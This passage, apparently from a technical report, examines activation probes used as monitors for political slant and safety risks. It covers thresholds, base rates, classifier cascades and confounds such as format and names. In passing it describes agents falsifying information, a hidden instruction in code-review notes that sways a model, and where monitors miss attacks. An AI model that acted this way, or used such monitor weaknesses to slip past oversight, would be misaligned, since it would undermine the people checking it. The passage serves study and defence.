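The itinerary example had only one harmless request around the harmful one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on prompts as long as several books. They trained the probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. To make the long prompts, they surrounded short requests with computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

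| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

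The mean fails because the ordinary tokens dilute the attack. If an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 on each token and the other 900,000 tokens score 0, the average is less than 0.001. Learned attention helps too little at this length. Even if each attack token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack gets only a tenth of the total weight.

Taking a maximum prevents the dilution, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless answer of 500 tokens has a 39% chance of triggering a false alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, but it still rises with length. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, which added up the maxima from 20 attention heads, caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82% of the long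 harmless prompts.

Another weakness of the moving-average probe is that Kramár and colleagues trained it with the plain mean and switched to the moving average only when they used it. Besides its false alarms on long prompts, it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Researchers make a bigger change between training and use when they fit a political probe to one token per text and then score every token with it.

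As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that applies attention within short windows and then takes the maximum across them. It handled long prompts well, although they had trained it only on short ones. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about equally well, missing 1.3% of long attacks with 1.2% false alarms, but its training required 22 times the resources.

For political slant, the best rule also depends on what counts as slanted. Liberal and conservative scores have opposite signs, so they cancel out in the mean if an essay gives each side equal space, but the maximum would still flag that essay. An operator who wants to know whether an answer as a whole favours one side therefore needs some form of average. Someone looking for one partisan paragraph in a long document needs to score smaller windows of text, which may also raise an alarm on a fair summary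 of one party's position.

### Setting the threshold

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up to Tam's study of congressional tweets, gives enough detail to estimate a threshold's error rates. At layer 18, the Democratic tweets average −0.086 with a standard deviation of 0.073, and the Republican tweets average 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097. A threshold of zero is 1.18 standard deviations above the Democratic average and 0.82 below the Republican one. If the scores are normally distributed, about 12% of Democratic tweets and 20% of Republican tweets would fall on the wrong side. Moving the threshold reduces the errors for one party and increases them for the other.

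The normal distribution is only an approximation here. Two normal distributions with these averages and spreads would give an AUC of 0.91, a little below the 0.935 that Tam measured.

Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm for Republican text, and the operator accepts false alarms on only 1% of Democratic tweets. The threshold must then be 0.084, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the Democratic average. Only 48% of Republican tweets score higher than that, so the monitor misses about half of them despite its high AUC of 0.935.

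Because the spreads are unequal, using the same threshold on both sides of zero can flag different shares of each party's texts. On Tam's figures, raising an alarm whenever a score is more than 0.2 from zero would flag 11% of Republican tweets and 6% of Democratic ones. To treat both sides alike, the operator needs a separate threshold for each, and has to decide whether "alike" means flagging equal shares of each party's texts or having equal error rates. Zero may also not be the neutral point, since the prompts that Llama answered even-handedly scored around 0.17.

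Safety probes show the same gap between a high AUC and the detection rate at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and others as evidence that linear probes can reliably detect deception across varied datasets. But in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of the agent runs with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%. McKenzie and colleagues' own probes had an average AUC above 0.91, and the best caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

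False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless texts researchers test. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but on 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it. A political monitor would probably also raise more false alarms on neutral answers about abortion or taxes and on quotations from politicians, so an operator who tested it on recipes and programming questions would underestimate its false-alarm rate on political text.

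Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2, then chose the thresholds with the lowest weighted average error on a separate set of data. With these weights, cutting false alarms on one set of ordinary prompts by 0.1 percentage points justifies missing up to one percentage point more of the attacks in another set. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much a false alarm annoys a user. An operator who only wants to sample answers for researchers to read could give missed cases a much higher weight.

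### When most answers are not slanted

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common slanted answers are, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 1%, or 10,000, are slanted. A monitor that detects 90% of these raises 9,000 correct alarms. If it also flags 5% of the other 990,000 answers, it raises 49,500 false alarms. Only about 15% of the 58,500 alarms are then correct.

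In general, if p is the share of slanted answers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If only one answer in a thousand is slanted, the share of alarms that are right falls from 15% to less than 2%. When slanted answers are rare, the false-alarm rate f affects this share much more than the detection rate d does. If one answer in a hundred is slanted, a monitor with McKenzie and colleagues' rates of 43% detection and 1% false alarms would be right in 30% of its alarms, twice the share in the first example, but it would miss more than half of the slanted answers. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, 91% of alarms would be right even if the monitor detected only half of the slanted answers.

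These calculations need a value for p, which the operator of a political monitor may not know. The operator can estimate it by having people read a random sample of answers, including answers that raised no alarm. The same sample would show how many slanted answers the monitor misses.

### A second, costlier check

An operator can also send every alarm to a second reviewer, such as a large language model or a person. Suppose this reviewer confirms 90% of the slanted answers it sees and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. It reads 58,500 answers instead of a million, so the review costs about 6% as much as checking everything.

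| | Slanted answers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| With a second check that makes unrelated errors | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| With a second check that confirms 40% of false alarms | 8,100 | 19,800 | 29% |

The last row shows what happens if both checks make mistakes on the same texts. For example, the probe and the second model might both flag a quotation from a party's manifesto as slanted. A second check therefore helps most if its errors have different causes from the probe's.

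There is some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different errors, which makes them useful to combine. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers at Anthropic combined a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a small text classifier to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Errors were more independent between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. The combination resisted attacks better than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with that of a weaker language model worked better than using either alone.

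McKenzie and colleagues divided the work differently from the method in the table. They ranked the texts by probe score, sent those nearest the middle to the language model and trusted the probe on the rest. With one fine-tuned model, checking 40% of the texts gave the same AUC as checking all of them. But half the texts in their test sets were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was also where the probe was least certain. If only 1% of answers are slanted, the middle of the ranking is almost all ordinary answers, so the language model would mostly check those instead of the answers the probe is least certain about.

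Kramár and colleagues avoid this by setting two thresholds on the score. The system treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and prompts above the upper one as attacks, and it sends only those in between to Gemini. Their best combination sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. For political slant, it may be wise to check the highest scores as well, since a text can get an extreme score for being typical of a party's language without being a slanted answer.

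Companies have moved to such systems mainly because of cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safety training about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Anthropic's first text classifiers raised the cost of running its models by 23.7%, while its new two-stage system adds about 1%, according to the company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of requests in normal use, and that nobody got detailed answers to all eight test questions in more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks.

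A false-alarm rate of 0.05% may be harder to achieve for political content than for weapons requests. Detailed requests for help building a weapon are rare and fairly distinct from ordinary conversation. But millions of people ask about taxes or immigration, and reasonable readers disagree about which answers are slanted.

### What activations add to the finished text

A text classifier could also look for political slant, and it would work with any model's output. In tests so far, large language models that read the text were usually at least as accurate as probes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best language model in McKenzie and colleagues' study caught 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the best probe. In Kramár and colleagues' main comparison, the weighted error was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.6% for the selected probe.

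Activations might still contain something that the text does not, such as why the model gave an answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether the person who wrote a forum post had behaved badly, and the user hinted at the answer they wanted. In another, the model reviewed a proposed code change, and the accompanying notes contained a hidden instruction to accept it. The researchers also ran each case without the hint or instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the hint or instruction had changed the model's answer, which the text of one conversation does not directly show.

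Oldfield and colleagues used monitors that were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights that became active after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had computed during it. To find out how much the original computation mattered, they trained other monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. They paraphrased the text, put the same words into a single message with speaker labels, or added an instruction at the start. The same model processed the altered version, and the monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

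The monitors with access to the original computation did best in all four models, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in the main comparison. Those that worked from the single labelled message reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those that worked from paraphrases reached 0.87 to 0.91. The best monitors beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Their advantage was larger for conversations in which paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, where the exact wording had presumably settled a close decision.

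Someone who has kept only a transcript can therefore run it through the model again and recover most of what a live monitor would have found. *AgentDecept* used a different model to process the transcripts. Google's Gemini produced them, and the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed them. The probe detected falsification with an AUC of 0.979 without access to Gemini's own computation, so the signal must have been in the transcripts, and GLM's activations put it in a form that a simple probe could use.

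Political slant in a finished essay is also a property of the text, so the original activations probably add little to what a good reader could find there. They may add more in explaining why the model took a position. For example, a single answer from one of the models that moved right for a right-leaning questioner does not show what the model would have written for someone else. Oldfield and colleagues' hint task resembles this case, but they did not test political questions, and the average gain on the hint task was small.

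A probe's remaining advantages are that it uses little compute and is fast. It can give a score before the model has finished a sentence, while a separate language model has to process the text itself. Studies have tested the speed advantage less thoroughly. Kramár and colleagues monitored only users' prompts and did not examine whether a probe could stop an answer partway.

### How many examples a probe needs

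Kim and colleagues fitted their probes to 552 lawmakers, and Tam used more than 190,000 tweets. Someone monitoring a particular chatbot would rather fit a probe to that chatbot's own answers, but if it is usually even-handed, few of its answers will be clearly slanted.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonest answers. They trained the probes with as few as one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For linear probes, they weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally. Using all the negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to the AUC. Extra negatives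 may help by showing how activations vary in ordinary text, so that the probe can ignore this variation.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam messages modelled on the real ones. Adding a moderate number of these synthetic messages helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Using them to multiply the examples by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style.

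Larger models tended to need fewer examples, though not in every comparison. Tyagi and Heimersheim stress that spam is a simple concept for a modern model. Political slant is probably harder, because people disagree about it more than they do about spam. The extra negatives helped less when the researchers applied the email probes to text messages. The AUC rose by only 0.012, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about three percentage points.

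Training a probe further on a few examples from the setting where it will be used can improve it. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then continued training it on examples from each test dataset. As few as 32 of these, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the results, and with more examples the probe outperformed the best language model they had prompted for the task. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. A political probe trained on tweets could similarly be trained further on a few dozen labelled chatbot answers. These should include neutral ones, because Tam's training data is labelled only Democratic or Republican.

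Measuring how well the monitor works takes more data than training it. To set a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an operator needs thousands of ordinary answers, since a thousand would produce only about one false alarm at that rate. Slanted answers are harder to collect. If the monitor catches nine of ten slanted answers kept for testing, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

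## What else moves the score besides political position

A linear probe uses anything in the activations that helps predict its labels. If the conservative examples in its training data also share a party, a kind of name or a formal style of writing, these traits raise the score too, and may do so even for text that isn't conservative. Leask and Al Moubayed list such spurious correlations as a weakness of linear probes.

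### Party

Party is the hardest of these traits to separate from ideology, because the two parties' voting scores barely overlap. A probe that detected only each lawmaker's party would still reach a Spearman correlation of 0.75 to 0.87 with the scores, depending on how it orders members of the same party.

A Spearman correlation is an ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Suppose the parties are equal in size and do not overlap, and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. Democrats then fill the lower half and Republicans the upper half, and the variance of the ranks is 1/12. If a probe gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another, tied lawmakers share their group's average rank, which is 0.25 for Democrats and 0.75 for Republicans. Each is 0.25 from the overall average, so the variance of the probe's ranks is 0.25², or 1/16. The covariance with the true ranks is also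 1/16, which gives

correlation = (1/16) ÷ √(1/12 × 1/16) = √(3/4) ≈ 0.87

Now suppose that the probe separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random. The covariance is still 1/16, since a random order adds nothing to it. But the probe's ranks now cover the whole scale and have a variance of 1/12, so

correlation = (1/16) ÷ (1/12) = 3/4 = 0.75

If the parties have shares p and q of the seats, the two results become √(3pq) and 3pq. A 55–45 split lowers them only to 0.86 and 0.74.

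The lower figure is the fairer benchmark for Kim and colleagues, whose best single heads reached 0.846 to 0.861. A ridge probe produces practically no ties between lawmakers, and any variation unrelated to ideology changes the order of members within each party. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and its rank correlation within each party is w, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25w. Llama-2's 0.854 then implies a w of about 0.42, and the 0.870 for its 32 best heads combined implies a w of about 0.48. If the probe puts some lawmakers on the wrong side of the party line, w would generally have to be higher to produce the same overall correlation.

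The probes probably capture some of the ordering of members within each party, but this is an inference from a single number. Kim and colleagues report only correlations across the whole Congress, and their R² of 0.82 to 0.83 could come entirely from differences between the parties. For example, if the party averages were −0.4 and 0.5 and the standard deviation within each party were 0.15, party alone would account for 90% of the variation.

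Even if scores correlated clearly with political position within each party, the probe might be detecting how strongly a name is associated with a party rather than ideology. A model may represent a Democrat who often sides with Republicans as less clearly a Democrat, and such a probe would place that person near the middle.

Researchers could measure what a probe detects beyond party by shuffling the voting scores among Democrats and, separately, among Republicans. A probe fitted to the shuffled scores can learn only party, so it should reach about 0.75, and the real probe's lead over it would show how much else the real probe detects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to probes that predict which intermediate states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model solve a task. States from early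 in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Names

A probe fitted to lawmakers' names may also depend on what the model has learned about famous people. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023), O'Hagan and Schein concede that a reader might be unimpressed when a model links senators' names to their ideology, because the training data surely contains many passages that state the link directly. Detecting slant in a text is harder, since it often requires background knowledge and inference.

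In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a student paper from Brown University, Nourji (2026) tested how much a name contributes when the task is not political. Nourji repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment on the 116th Congress with three models, then asked the models to reverse the letters of the lawmaker's name and output only the result, instead of writing a political statement. The labels were still the real voting scores.

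| Spearman correlation of the best head | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a political statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Request to reverse the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

When Nourji shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about zero, so searching through hundreds of heads does not explain the results. The correlations in the reversal task are close to the 0.75 that party alone would produce. This suggests that the model retrieves a politician's party whatever the task and retrieves more detail when the request is political, though the figures would look much the same if a political request only made the party information more reliable.

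A name can also contain political information when the model has never encountered the person. First names often indicate gender, and surnames can indicate ethnicity or region. If the parties differ in gender, ethnicity or region, a probe can use those cues. Nourji suggests running the probes on names of people who are not politicians, which would help separate the effect of the name from the effect of what the model knows about the person. A probe that gave systematically different scores to invented names would have learned something about types of names.

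For monitoring, it matters most whether the original probe responds to a name in a non-political task. Nourji tested this only indirectly, by fitting new probes to the reversal prompts and comparing which heads were most predictive in each task. Across all heads, performance on the reversal task correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 with performance on the political tasks, which included one on the European Parliament. The correlation between the 116th Congress and three earlier ones was 0.95 to 0.99. The political information therefore seems to be in partly the same heads in the reversal and political tasks. A better test would be to apply the probe fitted to political statements directly to the reversal prompts. If its scores still followed the lawmakers' ideology, a monitor could flag a list of senators' birthdays as partisan text.

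It is not surprising that the models retain political information they do not need for reversing letters. Belinkov describes training models with two colleagues on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

### Roles and quoted views

Instructions earlier in a conversation can also affect the score. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Google's Gemma 3 4B write 270 research article introductions as a British or Chinese academic. They averaged the activations over each generated text, excluding the prompt, and fitted a probe that identified the assigned nationality with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968. Yet they found no significant differences between the British and Chinese texts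 in sentence structure, hedging or the other features they measured.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes cultural patterns that hardly show in its writing. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detected the instruction to write as a Chinese academic. That instruction remains in the prompt, and attention can copy information from it to every later token. The study's controls do not rule this out, because all of its prompts contained such an instruction. The researchers could test it by giving the finished texts to the model without the original prompts and scoring them again.

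The researchers fit a classifier to counts of words and word pairs in the texts, and its accuracy was only 0.371. This is worse than guessing, probably because each prompt template produced three British and three Chinese texts with similar vocabulary. When the researchers held out one British text, most of the remaining texts from its template were Chinese, which would push the classifier toward the wrong label. The result is therefore weak evidence that the texts contain no trace of nationality.

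If a user mentions being a Republican or asks for a speech by one, that information might shift the score even if the answer is the same one everybody else gets. An operator who wants to detect tailoring may find this useful, but should not treat such a score as evidence of slanted text.

Text that reports a political view without supporting it can also move the score. In the essays that Kim and colleagues coloured by token, arguments were red or blue even when the text attributed them to one side. Near the end of the abortion essay, however, Mistral wrote without attribution that "the right to choose is a fundamental human right". A monitor for slant should react to that sentence and ignore the earlier summaries of each side, but a probe that responds to the content of an argument will react to both.

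To test whether a probe detects the side a text takes or only the argument it discusses, researchers can score several versions of the same claim. One text might assert that a tax cut will help workers, another might report that its supporters believe it will, and a third might call that belief mistaken. If all three get the same score, the probe detects the argument and not the side.

### Balanced answers with Republican scores

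In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam found that a model that gave balanced answers scored on the Republican side of zero. She gave 84 prompts to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only been through pre-training, and to the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and norms. The prompts were mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues, historical events and science. Some had no obvious political content, such as one about the best way to cook a steak. She projected each model's activation at layer 18 onto the partisan direction from her study of congressional tweets.

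| Score at layer 18 | Average | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets | −0.086 | 0.073 | not given |
| Republican tweets | 0.080 | 0.097 | not given |
| 84 prompts, base model | 0.101 | 0.235 | −0.500 to 1.253 |
| 84 prompts, Instruct model | 0.169 | 0.070 | −0.011 to 0.388 |

On the Instruct model, the prompts' average score is 0.92 standard deviations above the average for Republican tweets. If the scores are normally distributed, the average prompt scored higher than about 82% of Republican tweets. A threshold of 0.084 would have falsely flagged only 1% of Democratic tweets, but it would have flagged nearly nine in ten of these prompts.

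Yet Tam describes the Instruct model's text as balanced on every political prompt. On abortion, that text called the issue "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side. The base model continued the same prompt by declaring abortion a right. It also finished a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice and called Medicare for All a disaster. Tam reports no ratings by other readers, but from her examples it is hard to see how anyone could place the Instruct model's answers to the right of most Republican tweets.

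Other studies have found that language models lean left. Tam attributes the difference between their results and hers to the test format, since a questionnaire that requires a model to agree or disagree does not let it present both sides. This may explain why her prompts produced no visible lean to the left, but not why the scores were on the right.

### Where the 0.169 comes from

To explain the positive scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder that she had trained on the layer-18 activations for the congressional tweets. It approximates an activation h as a constant vector b, called the decoder bias, plus a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active, z. Projecting both sides onto the partisan direction ω gives

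h · ω = b · ω + Σ z (d · ω) + error

On average over the 84 prompts, the decoder bias contributed 0.114 to the score, the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. The features that pushed the score to the right added 0.232 in total, and those that pushed it to the left subtracted 0.191.

Feature 32143 contributed most to the partisan score on every prompt except the one about steak. The tweets that activate it most strongly cover topics from fentanyl to civil rights, but they share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited sources. Eighteen of the top twenty are by Republicans. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal, itemised style that instruction training encourages, and that it raises the score because Republicans in Congress happened to use this style more in their tweets.

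The feature accounts for 79% of the net contribution of all features, partly because the other features nearly cancel each other out. Its average contribution was about 0.03, which is 14% of all rightward contributions and about a fifth of the total score of 0.169. The exact size of its contribution is also uncertain. Tam gives its alignment with the partisan direction, which is how much the score rises per unit of the feature, as 0.027. But in her steering experiments, adding 6 units raised the score by 0.44, or 0.073 per unit. At that rate, the feature would contribute 0.09, twice the net total for all features.

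Most of the score comes from the constant of 0.114. This is too large to be the average position of congressional tweets along the partisan axis, which is how Tam explains it. Every tweet in the data is labeled Democratic or Republican, so the overall average must lie between the party averages she reports, −0.086 for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans. With equal numbers of tweets from each party, it would be −0.003.

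One possible explanation is that the decoder bias differs from the average. An autoencoder learns the bias together with its features, and the features can offset a bias that is too high or too low. On tweets, the features would have to contribute between −0.03 and −0.20 on average, ignoring the error term. Neither the bias nor its share of the score would then have political meaning by itself.

Alternatively, Tam may have subtracted the average from the tweet scores but not from the prompt scores. The party averages lie almost symmetrically around zero, as they would after such a subtraction. The prompts would then be 0.055 above the average tweet, less than the average Republican tweet's 0.080, which would explain much of the puzzle. Her formula includes no such step, so this is only a guess. The scales may also differ, because a push of 6 along the full partisan direction moved the score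 by 12, so the direction had a length of 2 in that calculation. Anyone with the activations could settle these questions by scoring tweets and prompts with the same program.

Tam also supports her view that the offset is not political by reporting that five features she had identified as clearly political, such as one for attacks on the Biden administration, were at zero in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. In the base model they were active on a few. However, the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features of each activation and sets the rest to zero, so a weak political feature would look the same as an absent one. The labels are also not fully reliable. In the base model, the feature for social-justice advocacy also responded to prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

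The evidence thus supports Tam's explanation by style for part of the offset, perhaps a fifth of it. The rest has no established cause.

### One probe for two models

Tam also concludes that instruction training leaves the model's partisan structure intact but disconnects it from the text. The Instruct model's scores spanned less than a quarter of the range of the base model's. But she fitted the probe only to the Instruct model's activations, so the comparison cannot show whether the base model had the same partisan direction. She warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions.

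The narrower range may also have a mundane cause. The base model continued Tam's unfinished sentences, while the Instruct model often started new ones, as chat models do when prompts are in their usual conversation format. If Tam used this format and took the activation at the end of the prompt, every Instruct score would come from the same marker token, while each base model score would come from the last word of the sentence. Scores taken at identical tokens would probably vary less along any direction, partisan or not. Tam could check this by measuring the spread along randomly chosen directions.

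Tam's second argument comes from a steering experiment, in which she added multiples of five feature directions to both models' activations at layer 18 and had them complete 12 prompts. When she steered along the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called diversity programs in the federal government "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. The partisan scores shifted by exactly the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as a sign that the Instruct model's representations still change but no longer affect its text.

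The identical shifts follow from arithmetic. If a researcher adds α times a direction d to the activation h and then projects the sum onto ω, the new score is

(h + αd) · ω = h · ω + α(d · ω)

The change, α(d · ω), does not depend on h, so it is the same for any two models and even for random activations. Tam notes this when she presents the numbers. She would need to measure the change at a later layer, with a probe fitted there, to find out whether it persists inside each model.

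The difference between the texts still suggests that the feature directions have a political meaning in the base model and that the Instruct model resists pushes along them. It also shows that the score can change a lot without a matching change in the text. Pushing along the anti-Biden feature raised the score by 1.46, almost nine times the distance between the average Democratic and the average Republican tweet, but the Instruct model's answer remained balanced. In Tam's earlier study, pushing along the full partisan direction did change the Instruct model's text.

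### Why zero is not neutral

A probe fitted to party labels learns to separate Democratic from Republican tweets. Its training data has no texts labelled as neutral, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a text is neutral. *The Neutral Mask* also leaves out of its score the constant that logistic regression normally adds, so zero may not even be the point where the predicted odds of the two parties are even.

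Kim and colleagues' probes have a similar problem. Their labels run from −1 to 1, and zero is just the middle of the voting scale, where few members of Congress are. Their regression also has no constant. If the average activation on ordinary text differs from the average on the lawmaker prompts, every score can shift in one direction.

In their appendix, token scores for essays that answered neutrally worded requests averaged 0.048 for Vicuna, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.143 for Mistral. The researchers suggest that Mistral may have a conservative skew. But in another experiment, in which the models wrote statements on the same topics, the unsteered text from all three was rated on the liberal side of the midpoint. Mistral's higher score may therefore reflect something other than political position.

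The two results come from different texts. Mistral wrote the essays in response to requests to discuss or summarise an issue, while the statements began with "I believe that", which prompts the model to take a side. Mistral may therefore have written somewhat conservative essays and liberal statements. The paper also describes the rating scale inconsistently, with the highest value meaning "strongly liberal" in one place and conservative in another. Only the second version fits the examples of steered text, so the statements do seem to have been rated liberal. An offset in the probe scores would explain the mismatch even if Mistral's politics were the same in both sets of texts.

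The differences between the models are also hard to interpret because the scores vary much more in Mistral. Divided by each model's standard deviation, the average scores are 0.13 for Vicuna, 0.15 for Llama-2 and 0.22 for Mistral. Mistral's average is still the highest, but no longer by a factor of nearly three.

### Baselines and control tasks

Belinkov begins his criticism of probing by asking what a result should be compared with. On its own, a score of 87.8 could be high or low. He describes studies that use a floor, such as always guessing the most common label or probing a network with random weights, and others that use a ceiling, such as human performance or a separate model trained without restrictions. For a political probe, useful floors would be predictions from party alone and a classifier that counts words. The ceiling could be the performance of people who read the same texts.

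The word-counting baseline matters because probes can learn vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests, including one fitted to the activations of a small Gemma model. That probe was 99.6% accurate on requests like those in its training data, but only 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests. The researchers compared such probes with a simple classifier that uses only short word sequences. They reasoned that if the classifier did about as well, the probes might have learned similar surface patterns instead of the meaning of harm.

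Another concern is that a probe may memorise its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that they could solve only by memorising. The real task was to identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. They defined the probe's selectivity as

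selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights could improve selectivity, but dropout, a popular method of preventing overfitting, did not reliably do so.

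Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Accuracy was slightly higher in ELMo's first layer than in its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but selectivity was 5.4 points higher in the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. Political probing studies that choose the head or layer with the highest accuracy may likewise pick the one where names or favourite phrases are easiest to recognise.

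The method suits some political probes better than others. Each lawmaker's name occurs only once in Kim and colleagues' data, so a probe cannot use a random label memorised in training to predict someone else's. Shuffling the labels therefore produced correlations close to chance. In Tam's data, the same authors recur, so a researcher could give each author a random party, label all of that author's tweets with it and fit a probe. If the probe predicted the invented parties of new tweets well, it would have to be recognising the authors, and such recognition might also explain part of the AUC of 0.935.

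Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences than to properties of words. The method also assumes that the activations cannot contain the random labels, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The probe in that paper scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe compared, although another of the paper's experiments indicated the opposite.

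A more basic limit is that a probe can have high selectivity while detecting only a confound such as format, even though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes high selectivity as indicating that the activations genuinely encode the target property. Suppose a probe detects only whether a text is a numbered list, and Republicans write more lists. The probe predicts the real party labels better than chance and random labels no better than chance, so it passes the test without having learned anything about politics. Control tasks can expose memorisation, but researchers have to vary a trait separately from party to expose its effect.

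### Matched texts

Researchers can do this by writing the same argument in several styles. In the following invented example, a probe scores a liberal and a conservative argument about taxes, each written once as ordinary prose and once as a numbered list:

| | Ordinary prose | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal argument | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Conservative argument | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Changing the argument moves the score by 0.18, and changing the format moves it by 0.12. The liberal argument written as a list scores slightly on the conservative side. An operator can subtract the format's effect if it always adds the same amount, but no single correction will work if it adds more to conservative arguments than to liberal ones.

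The same approach can improve the training data. Tam could select her tweets so that formal, itemised ones are equally common in both parties, or give more weight to the rarer combinations of format and party. Format would then no longer help predict party, so the regression would be less likely to use it. Hu and colleagues' paired comments on headlines matched the two sides by subject but not by style.

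Matching can also remove part of what a monitor should detect. An answer about immigration that discusses only crime may favour one side even if every sentence is neutral in tone. A probe trained on texts matched by subject is unlikely to learn to respond to that choice of subject.

Researchers can only match traits they have thought of. Leask and Al Moubayed offer a way to look for others. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations while keeping the probe's performance. Researchers could then read the texts that produced those activations. If the texts with large positive weights were all press releases, for example, format would be a likely influence on the score.

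### Calibrating on neutral text

An operator can correct the zero point by scoring neutral texts of the kind that the monitor will see, and then computing

calibrated score = (score − average for neutral texts) ÷ their standard deviation

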